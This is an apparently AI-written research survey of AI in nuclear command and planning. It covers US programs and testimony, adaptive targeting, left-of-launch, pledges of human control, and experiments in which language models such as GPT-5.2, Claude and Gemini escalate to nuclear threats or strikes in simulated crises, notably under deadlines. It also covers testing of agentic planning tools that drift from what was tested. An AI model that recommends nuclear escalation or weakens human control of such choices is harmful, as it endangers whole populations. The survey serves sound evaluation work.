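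Officials have also confirmed a use of AI in early warning. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a program called Pathfinder. The North American Aerospace Defense Command, which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, uses it to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that used to feed separate systems. The primer also lists maintenance, translation and operator training among the uses of AI in nuclear command systems. It calls these tools narrow, meaning that each does a particular task within fixed limits.

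They add that the people responsible for nuclear systems have historically preferred software whose reasoning they can follow, predict and verify, and that much of it always gives the same output for the same input. An allocation optimiser can meet that standard, but it would be much harder for a language model that drafts a different option for each request. This is a reason to expect nuclear staffs to adopt language models later than conventional staffs do.

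### What commanders say they want

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command, gave Congress the command's annual posture statement. It was the first to devote a section to AI and nuclear command systems, according to the primer *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). Cotton described AI as "central" to modernising those systems and wanted to use it to process data, share information with allies and support decisions.

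Official language has changed. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI directly and referred only to new technology for displaying information and analysing data. Mishra and Reiner see the change as a sign that AI is becoming part of nuclear command and that the process is gaining momentum.

Cotton's wording suggests that the process was at an early stage. He saw opportunities "to bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear systems architecture, and he told Congress that his command needed data scientists with the right expertise. A staff that had already built AI into its nuclear systems would not describe a gap. But such testimony is partly a request for money and people, so a commander may exaggerate his plans, and secrecy may keep him from mentioning existing uses. His statement is strong evidence that the command wanted to adopt AI, but weak evidence of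 how much it was already using it.

At Strategic Command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, Correll said that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while replacing its nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers and modernising the command network, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*.

### Revising targets during a war

Adaptive targeting means revising the list of targets during a conflict as new information arrives. Saltini and colleagues describe it as the last step in a chain. Sensors detect a missile launch, decision-support systems work out where the missile is going and what it could do, and the targeting system then reorders the targets and response options. They expect AI to let software generate, evaluate and rank strike options continuously, where older systems relied on fixed flight profiles and supply arrangements. Their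 version includes an operator who can override the system and a feedback loop for reassessing the data.

An invented case shows what such a system could do. Suppose a country has assigned 200 weapons in pairs to an enemy's 100 silos, each holding one missile, and each weapon has a 0.8 chance of destroying its silo. The enemy then fires 40 of its missiles. The original plan would send 80 weapons at empty silos and leave an average of 2.4 loaded ones standing. Spreading all 200 weapons over the 60 loaded silos would reduce that average to about 0.35. Planners could instead keep two weapons on each loaded silo and hold the other 80 in reserve. The same software could therefore support a more complete attack or a larger reserve, depending on the campaign constraints the staff enters.

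An error in the new information could undo all of this. If the enemy had fired nothing and the software wrongly recorded 40 loaded silos as empty, the revised plan would leave all 40 missiles untouched, while the original plan would have left about four. American early warning guards against this kind of error by raising an alert only when at least two independent types of sensor detect a threat. A planning staff could apply the same rule before deleting a target.

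Whether anyone already uses AI in this way has to be inferred. Saltini and colleagues say that much of the system is secret and that they drew their conclusions from public documents. One of these, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, lists "adaptive nuclear planning" as an essential function of the command system. That shows only that the Pentagon wants plans that can change quickly, as it has for decades. That adaptive planning means AI tools continuously re-ranking strike options is the primer's interpretation, and the footnote for that passage cites a paper published in 2021, before the review came out.

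The primer also concludes, less convincingly than it argues its other points, that the integration of cutting-edge AI is "highly likely" to be under way. It cites an agreement that gave researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories access to OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's classified work with the Department of Energy to evaluate Claude's performance and risks in the nuclear domain. These laboratories do research on weapons, while Strategic Command produces the war plans, so testing a model in a laboratory is almost no evidence that targeting officers use it. Two months later, two of the three people who wrote the primer said that the AI going into nuclear command systems was still narrow, which fits Cotton's testimony better.

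The primer describes two kinds of existing decision-support software. One tracks the readiness of nuclear forces without anyone having to ask each unit. The other, used in command centres, quickly shows leaders their options and the likely consequences. Neither can launch anything on its own. Both descriptions would fit ordinary databases and calculations as well as machine learning, but they confirm that American leaders would see their nuclear options through a computer program.

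Outside experts mostly expect AI to reach targeting late. Saltini and colleagues call adaptive targeting a secondary application, after warning and decision support. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* likewise predicts that AI's role will grow first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools, and probably in other areas later.

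### Stopping missiles before launch

"Left of launch" means action against missiles before they fly, such as a cyberattack, sabotage, or an air or missile strike on launchers and the facilities that support them. The name refers to a timeline that runs from left to right, with the launch in the middle. In June 2026 The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argued that the AI behind the opening attack on Iran was coming to the nuclear arsenal, and that the military was building AI into systems that predict launches and identify what to hit to prevent them.

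The documents behind the article partly support this. In a 2014 memo, the heads of the US Army and Navy asked for a long-term approach to missile defence that would include left-of-launch methods and other means that don't use physical force. The first Trump administration's missile defence review went further. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, said at the time that it placed attacks on an enemy's missiles alongside interceptors and protective measures such as hardening and dispersal. She considered this a first-strike capability and expected Russia and China to do the same. The United States has therefore been open for years to striking missiles on the ground. But the article's quotations from the memo and the review are about missile defence policy and contain no reference to AI.

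The connection to AI is mainly through one company, Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million contract with the US Air Force for an AI platform for strategic decision-making. Stanley McChrystal, a retired general, advises the company. The New Republic cites a 2024 report that Rhombus tracked North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client, and suggests that its software may therefore already be useful for left-of-launch operations. That is possible, but intelligence agencies track missile launches for many other reasons, and neither the contract nor the tracking work shows that a nuclear planning staff uses the software. The article makes a reasonable case for asking Strategic Command about it, but does not show that the command uses AI to plan such operations.

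Rhombus's accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. Its main product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were right. The New Republic remarks that this might not be good enough for starting a nuclear conflict. For rare events, the problem is much worse than that percentage suggests. Suppose an enemy prepares to launch on one day in 10,000, and a program is right 78 per cent of the time both on days when the enemy is preparing and on days when it is not. Over 10,000 days, the program would raise about 2,200 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 2,800 would be real. The company's predictions presumably covered many subjects, some of which may be far easier than others, so its accuracy on launches could be better or worse than the average.

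Rhombus told Politico that its software had also helped to calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that observers could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. This is the company's account of its own product, but it is plausible, because a program that can recognise launch preparations can sometimes also recognise that there are none.

Left-of-launch operations are dangerous for stability because the leader has to act on a prediction. A leader considering retaliation during an attack at least has sensor data showing missiles in the air, but before a launch there are only signs of preparation, which may come from a defensive alert. Shanahan, quoted in The New Republic, thinks the widespread use of AI to watch other countries' nuclear forces continuously would be especially destabilising.

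### A low priority for the Pentagon

Three days after The New Republic's article appeared, the American defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp gave a much calmer assessment. They said nuclear AI was one concern among many for the Pentagon and was "clearly taking a back seat" for the time being. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentioned some continuing work, such as using AI to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack. The Pentagon's main interest was in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran.

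Their judgement fits the statements by Cotton and Correll, and it is probably right about systems that the Pentagon builds specifically for nuclear forces. But they list planning first among the Pentagon's areas of focus, and Saltini and colleagues note that most American nuclear command systems also serve conventional missions. The output of a conventional AI tool could therefore enter a nuclear plan unlabelled, as Shanahan fears, through an intelligence database, a tanker schedule or a list of targets from Maven.

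That route is also an inference, and no public case confirms it. Still, a low priority for nuclear AI is less reassuring than it sounds, because heavy Pentagon spending on conventional planning tools may change nuclear planning as a side effect.

### Russia, China, Britain and France

Information about other nuclear powers is much scarcer. SIPRI (2026) surveyed AI in the nuclear postures and systems of China, India and the United States, relying heavily on technical, media and industry reports because the governments had not made their positions clear. It found that AI improves China's systems for command, communications, intelligence and surveillance, and that Chinese technical journals examine American advances in generative AI. These articles show that Chinese specialists are following the technology closely, but they are not evidence that a Chinese planning staff uses similar software.

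Saltini and colleagues point out that China has a simpler nuclear command network than the United States and doesn't have to fit new software to Cold War equipment. It could therefore adopt AI more quickly. It is unknown whether China has done so in nuclear planning, and its leaders' preference for tight political control might well slow adoption.

The best-known Russian example is Perimeter, the Soviet system also called Dead Hand. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses it as a forerunner of today's debate. Perimeter concerns automated launch, so it offers little evidence of how Russian officers choose targets or compare plans. Russia's command network is about as large and old as the American one, and Russia would face the same difficulties in modernising it. Outsiders' accounts beyond this are mostly guesswork.

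For the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States wrote a joint working paper on responsible practices for nuclear weapon states. SIPRI (2025) cites the paper among the main statements on human control. It describes what the three governments intend to do but does not list the software their planners use.

The News (2026), a Pakistani newspaper, reports SIPRI's view that AI in nuclear command is believed to be limited to support functions. That is probably the best available summary for all the nuclear powers, but it doesn't rule out AI drafting options or matching weapons to targets, which are also support functions because someone else gives the order.

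The imbalance in public information may affect stability. Chinese analysts can read American testimony, interviews and contract announcements, many of which present AI in the most impressive light, so they could overestimate American planning software. American analysts have little more than journal articles from which to judge China, and could overestimate its software because they have so little evidence.

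### What the promises of human control cover

In Lima, Peru, in November 2024, Biden and Xi promised human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp had called for such a commitment and regard China's agreement as a valuable first step. The statement does not mention the software that prepares a leader's options. The United States has separately made broader promises.

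| Statement | What stays under human control | Does it cover software that drafts options? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Strategic Command's testimony, March 2025 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons | Yes, if the command counts the software's work as critical |
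| Correll, June 2026 | "Decision-making" about strategic nuclear capabilities | Only if he meant planners' decisions as well as the president's |

Correll was speaking in an interview, so his shorter wording probably does not signal a change of policy. The word "informing" in the earlier testimony is still important. Suppose a program drafts 40 options, scores them by expected damage and shows a president the best three. The president picks one, so a human has made the decision, as Biden and Xi agreed. But the program has discarded the other 37, one of which may have been the only plan that spared the enemy's command posts. Under the wording of the testimony, a person should also have had some part in that selection.

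Even the broader promise depends on what it means for a person to be in the loop. An officer who studies all 40 options meets the requirement, but on a loose reading, so does one who glances at the program's three choices and clicks to approve them. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI report, has a chapter on the debate over human control and finds that countries' positions remain unclear and that they have no shared definition of "human-in-the-loop" or "meaningful human control". According to another SIPRI paper, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, China, Britain and France, have explicitly promised to keep human control over nuclear use.

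The Lima statement may be so narrow partly because nuclear specialists were reluctant to discuss AI at all. Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that people in his field tended to ask why they should take up AI when they had so many other problems. Launch decisions were also an easy subject for a promise, since neither government seems to have wanted a machine to make them, but a promise about planning software would touch on things that both sides keep secret.

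Later diplomacy has not limited which AI tools nuclear planners may use. Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in September 2026, and *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the United States then announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The discussions could still lead to something more specific, and SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026) makes recommendations for the next round.

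In November 2026, two months after the summit, the American Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* still described human control as a broad political principle that governments had to turn into operational safeguards. The association's earlier article, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, had proposed some. It called for technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. It also called for military officials in nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on how they reduce the risks, with independent audits. Nuclear planners would resist publishing much of this, but even a short report on whether AI ranks targets or drafts options would tell a rival more than any current statement does.

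## Experiments with people and language models in simulated nuclear crises

Nuclear planning staffs don't let outsiders watch them work, so researchers invent a crisis, change one detail and see whether people choose differently. They have also run such experiments with language models, which costs less and produces far more data. The experiments with people mostly measure reactions to a threat or to a machine's advice, while those with models measure which options a model picks in a game or questionnaire. Neither kind measures how a planning optimiser affects the staff who use it, so the results are only indirect evidence about planning.

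### An automated nuclear threat

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether a nuclear threat has more effect when a machine would carry it out. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Vladimir Putin had warned NATO, without threatening nuclear use, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Respondents then read another version, in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of either. Half read that Putin would decide whether to launch, and half that an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the order was real.

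After each version, respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said how far they would support crossing it. The first sample was 800 members of the public, in September 2023. Making the nuclear threat explicit had a large effect, whether Putin or an automated system would launch. The share who thought nuclear use likely rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher for the automated threat than for Putin's own, and 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line under the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent under Putin's.

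In that survey, respondents given the automated version read that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. A real system might let someone override it, so Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence and surveyed about 1,060 more people in February 2024. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

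In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read all three versions. The table gives their average answers.

| Measure | Warning without a nuclear threat | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of nuclear use by accident | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

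MPs gave almost the same estimates of the chance of deliberate or accidental nuclear use whether the threat was automated or Putin would decide. Yet their support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a difference of ten or eleven people in this sample. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to the public.

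Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that states may be tempted to automate nuclear launch to coerce others. They say in their opening summary that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The credibility finding holds for the public but not for the MPs, who are much closer to the people who would make such a decision.

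The experiment concerns automated launch, which planning tools don't do. It does show that a machine's role in a rival's forces can change what some politicians are willing to do, even when it doesn't change their estimate of the risk. But respondents knew for certain that the system existed and that Russia had switched it on. A government worried about a rival's planning software wouldn't be certain of either, and the experiment can't show whether doubt would make it more or less afraid. Schwartz and Horowitz leave the effects of uncertainty and the use of automation in targeting to later research.

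Their public samples also provide evidence about arms-race stability. Explicit nuclear threats made respondents keener to increase defence spending and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. Automation had no significant additional effect on either answer, perhaps because the explicit threats had already pushed responses close to their limits.

### Trust in a machine's advice

Automation bias is closer to what happens in a headquarters. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it with an identification task and a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. They varied whether the decision aid was a human or an AI and whether they described it as highly competent or less so, then measured how much people relied on it.

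People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how the aid was described also affected the results.

If military staffs behave the same way, a short introductory course could move officers from mild distrust of AI to too much trust. This is only a possibility, because the researchers could not assign people their knowledge of AI, and people who know more about it differ in other ways too. The sample may also not represent officers well. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 paired experiments in which the public and elites almost always reacted in the same direction, but they note that the two groups differ more on nuclear questions. Planning officers also have colleagues and procedures to check their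 work, unlike survey respondents.

Horowitz and Kahn, however, point to research in which people become more cautious about algorithms as a decision becomes more important. An officer might therefore distrust a program's recommendation of a nuclear target but accept the flight time or damage estimate behind it without much thought. In older experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people with an automated aid missed what it had not flagged, which suggests that such estimates deserve more attention than they get.

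In a 2023 study of war games, summarised by Schwartz and Horowitz, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer gave some groups of officers, officials and academics a way to exploit a cyber weakness in the opponent's nuclear command network. Many groups used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that had the exploit launched a nuclear attack. That figure needs to be compared with the rate among groups without the exploit, some of which may also have launched. The war games are still more relevant to concerns about planning tools than a survey is, because software that finds weaknesses in a rival's forces would put a real staff in a similar position.

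### Experts and models in 2024

In an early experiment in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to changes in the wording of the scenario and failed to reflect differences between opponents. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, more cautiously write that models *can* be more aggressive. They also note that the game contained no nuclear options, so it can't show whether models are more likely than experts to use nuclear weapons.

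In another 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and a few games ended in nuclear use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) describes 2024 Stanford war games with earlier versions of ChatGPT and Claude and with Meta's Llama-2 Chat. All of those models are out of date, but the comparison with experts is still useful because the two main studies of 2026 have no human players.

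### Payne's simulated crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. One had better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other had a larger army and 347 warheads.

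In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores Payne gave them, on a scale where 450 is the first tactical, or battlefield, nuclear strike and 1,000 is all-out war.

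At least one side reached the tactical level or higher in 95 per cent of games, and the level of strategic nuclear threats in 76 per cent. Each model took part in 14 games, counting its game against itself twice, so Payne's percentages correspond to these counts.

| Model | Reached the tactical level | Reached the level of strategic threats | Reached all-out war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
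| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 |

Threats rarely worked. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

Public discussion soon distorted the figure of 95 per cent. King's College London's own summary, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, gives it as the share of scenarios in which models threatened nuclear strikes. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says that models used nuclear weapons 95 per cent *of the time*, which is far too high. An average game had two players and lasted about 16 turns, so there were about 32 chances to use a nuclear weapon. If the probability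 of nuclear use were 9 per cent at each chance, independently of the others, 95 per cent of games would include at least one use. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, finds in Payne's data that even the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes on military facilities, or a more escalatory option, in at most 11 per cent of its moves.

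One of these models would therefore probably not recommend a nuclear strike if a staff consulted it once, but probably would at some point if they consulted it every day through a long crisis. The 95 per cent figure may also be slightly too high as a measure of actual nuclear use, because it includes everything scored above 450, even strategic threats in which nobody fires.

Payne expected newer versions to replace his models soon. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released successors to them.

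### The effect of deadlines

Twelve of the games had a deadline and nine did not. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most of any model's between the two. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its games and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six out of eight. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175, a nuclear alert, to 900.

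In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. On turn 19, with the game due to end on turn 20, it chose several tactical nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets" in the disputed area. In another game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had not carried out a nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won.

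Payne concludes that anyone testing a model for safety should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario. This applies to software that drafts military options, because a program that a staff found cautious in peacetime might behave differently when a wartime prompt says the front will collapse by morning.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline. Payne acknowledges that deadlines were tied to particular scenarios. The games without a deadline were about alliances and about rising and declining powers, while those with one included a threat to the regime's survival and a feared first strike. A cautious human leader might escalate further in the second group even without a deadline. The mix of opponents also differed, though against Claude alone GPT-5.2 went from three losses without a deadline to three wins with one.

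### Rules that reward escalation

The game's rules explain some of the violence. In each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game, so restraint was usually a losing strategy. A model about to lose at a deadline had little reason to hold back, because the score did not count civilian deaths and the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn.

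Payne describes GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games as a strategic failure, which it was under the game's rules. But a real leader who loses some territory without a nuclear war has done much better than one who wins it after exchanging nuclear strikes. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, one side slowly lost ground, and neither went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The Arsenal Exchange Model had the same fault as the game's rules when its objective ranked a war that destroyed most of RED's industry above no war.

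Another rule added accidents by giving each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going one to three steps higher than the model had chosen. The opponent saw only the result. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that these accidents could only escalate and that the totals for each model include them. The 21 games had 46 accidents. They caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, including the one that began as strikes limited to military targets. The only deliberate all-out war was Gemini's.

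Payne reports all this and stresses that GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. But he also writes that both Gemini and GPT "proved willing to reach 1000", and accidents are not evidence of willingness. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the 95 per cent figure. Three steps are enough to turn a nuclear alert into a tactical strike, so some games may count as nuclear use only because of the accident rule. Counting only the actions that the models chose would resolve this.

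Critics could also say that the profiles of the two countries prompted the models to act out the Cold War. Payne answers that some historical background is useful, since models draw on what people have written about strategy. He adds that each model played both sides and kept its own style, and that the three models behaved very differently given the same background. This shows that the background didn't determine what the models did, but it could still have influenced them, and no game used a different background to test this.

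### Asking the same question five times

Payne played each match once, which matters if a model's answers vary by chance. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, the company the Pentagon hired to build Thunderforge, measured that variation in August 2026. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied the country the model was advising and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. It gave each prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers.

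In the escalation scenarios, each model had five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model, and almost all of those choices were threats. The rate of nuclear use was below 2 per cent for every model and zero for Claude.

| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
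|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |

The percentages are shares of the escalation prompts. For about one prompt in five, GPT-5.2 gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations when only the order of the options changed. An officer who asked once would see one answer and a reason for it, with no sign that asking again might reverse it. Consistency does not imply caution, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

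By autumn 2026, newer releases had superseded at least six of the eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4. Jensen and colleagues stress that their findings apply to the versions they tested, not to the model families.

The country a model advised affected its answers more than the wording of the prompt did. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this may reflect real doctrine, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use, and a quarter of a sample of answers on China's behalf mentioned its policy of no first use. Jensen and colleagues therefore don't call the differences bias. Prompts that said the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response raised the share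 of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Jensen and colleagues also cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese instead of English.

Models look much more restrained in this benchmark than in Payne's games, and GPT-5.2 took part in both. Part of the difference comes from the number of choices a model makes. A model that chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time would still use nuclear weapons in about half of all games with 32 choices. The rest probably comes from the design of Payne's games, in which a rival also escalates, there may be a deadline, and restraint loses points. A planning tool could resemble either result, depending on how a staff used it, and neither result is the model's "true" readiness to use nuclear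 weapons.

Multiple-choice questions can also distort results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. In most of those, they combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. On arms control, they rejected the listed options in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14. A model can therefore look more hostile to arms control than it is if the only choices are to cooperate or refuse.

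### Models are not people

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object that war games exist to study human judgement, so a game between models produces data about models and provides little evidence of how people would fight a nuclear war. They are not surprised that models escalate, because the classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also overstate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private, where models cannot learn from them.

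This explanation is plausible but hard to test without access to the training data. GPT-5.2, which presumably learned from many of the same texts, was very restrained when it had no deadline. Payne partly agrees with the main objection. He thinks simulated crises can become a useful tool for studying strategy only if researchers check them against what is known about human reasoning.

The objection is much weaker when the question is what a drafting tool would propose, because a staff then needs data about models. But the data should come from the tool the staff would use. Jensen and colleagues point out that a working product, with its own instructions, documents and connected software, may behave differently from the base model and requires its own tests.

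The lack of real stakes is a problem for human players too. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by the scholar Emery that abstract, computer-assisted war games lead to more escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the human and ethical costs of war. If he is right, some of the aggression in Payne's games comes from the format. Payne suggests that models may also lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Abstract planning screens could also make a real staff more likely to escalate, since they show targets and scores without the people who would die.

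### No plan to hand over the decision

A commentary in AI Frontiers makes the more practical objection that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, would never surrender the most important decision of their lives to a machine. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. The commentary does predict that AI will make war between humans more likely, through arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that leave less time to respond.

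Payne agrees that no one proposes that language models should make nuclear decisions. He instead expects them to influence target selection, judgements about escalation and communication in a crisis. Jensen and colleagues similarly argue that models may shape the options that reach a leader. The objection is therefore right about the decision to launch but doesn't apply to a program that narrows a president's options beforehand.

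These experiments did not test whether that would change a president's choice, because none gave human players options written by software. Jensen and colleagues want future studies to examine whether models' tendencies alter the decisions people make with them. Panda and Reddie suggest using models in games with human players, for example to help a team think through the opponent's likely responses or to help the organisers judge an unusual move. Neither proposal has produced results yet.

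## Methods for testing a planning tool under campaign constraints

No published experiment has given a staff a planning tool and measured whether their plans made nuclear war more likely, and no government has published an agreed method for doing so. Militaries test software, and scholars have good ways of analysing campaigns. A test of stability would need to combine software testing with campaign analysis and examine the plan from the opponent's side.

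### Testing AI agents for military headquarters

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a published proposal. It covers AI agents that help commanders plan and direct forces, and it isn't specific to nuclear war. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched one such system, Agent Network, to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options, and promised to test it rigorously. To examine how much such testing could show, Richard and colleagues drew 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen specialists.

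Testers organise their results as an assurance case, which contains a claim about what must be true of the system, evidence from tests, and an argument for why the system should behave in use as it did in the tests. Suppose the claim is that a tool never plans a strike on a protected site, and the evidence is 1,000 test plans without one. Those tests show only that the tool probably makes this mistake less than about three times in 1,000 plans. A staff that requested 100 plans a day for a month could still get nine that include a strike on a protected site, even if its wartime requests were just like the test requests.

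Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weak part when the system is an agent. An agent chooses which sources to consult, remembers earlier sessions and hands tasks to other agents, so the system in the headquarters may soon differ from the one that passed the test. This can happen without a software update, so nothing prompts a new test. They suggest setting conditions under which test evidence expires and making a named person responsible for any remaining uncertainty. For example, a headquarters might decide that its results expire when the tool gains access to a new database.

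In one campaign planning scenario, an agent receives an objective, drafts options over a long planning cycle and passes parts of the work to other agents that model supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Two staffs that give it the same problem will get different plans, even if neither makes a mistake. A tester therefore has to measure how much the plans vary as well as how good each one is. Jensen and colleagues found similar variation when they asked language models the same crisis question five times.

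In another scenario, an agent recommends moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also recommends moving the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who groups both as "unit reassignments" and checks only one could easily miss the dangerous one. The same problem arises in planning for war with a nuclear power, because a warehouse and a warning radar may be the same kind of entry on a target list.

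Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can't currently support a broad claim that such a system is safe to use, but could support narrower claims as methods improve. Their examples include claims about a limited set of missions and about rules that other software enforces while the agent runs. The enforced rules look most useful for stability. For example, a separate program could block any plan that includes a listed site. Testers could check that program thoroughly even if the agent is unpredictable, but it couldn't protect a site that nobody has listed.

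They did not test a working system, and they note that secret programmes may already have solved some of these problems. They also left it to later research to determine whether people can supervise such a system. Their eight test headings include performance, robustness, security, safety and human-machine teaming. None covers the opponent's reaction, although a tester could treat escalation as a safety matter.

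### How campaign constraints enter a model

The basic weapon-target problem covers a single attack. To turn it into a campaign, a modeller adds time. Let $x_{ijt}$ be the number of weapons of type $j$ sent to target $i$ on day $t$. If $S_j$ is the stock of that weapon and $R_j$ is the number to keep for other opponents, the plan must satisfy

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t} x_{ijt} \le S_j - R_j$$

Other campaign constraints enter in similar ways.

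| Constraint | How it enters the model | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite stocks | A limit on the total used over all days | The plan runs out of weapons in mid-war |
| Reserves for other opponents | A deduction from the stock before the search starts | A second rival sees an opportunity |
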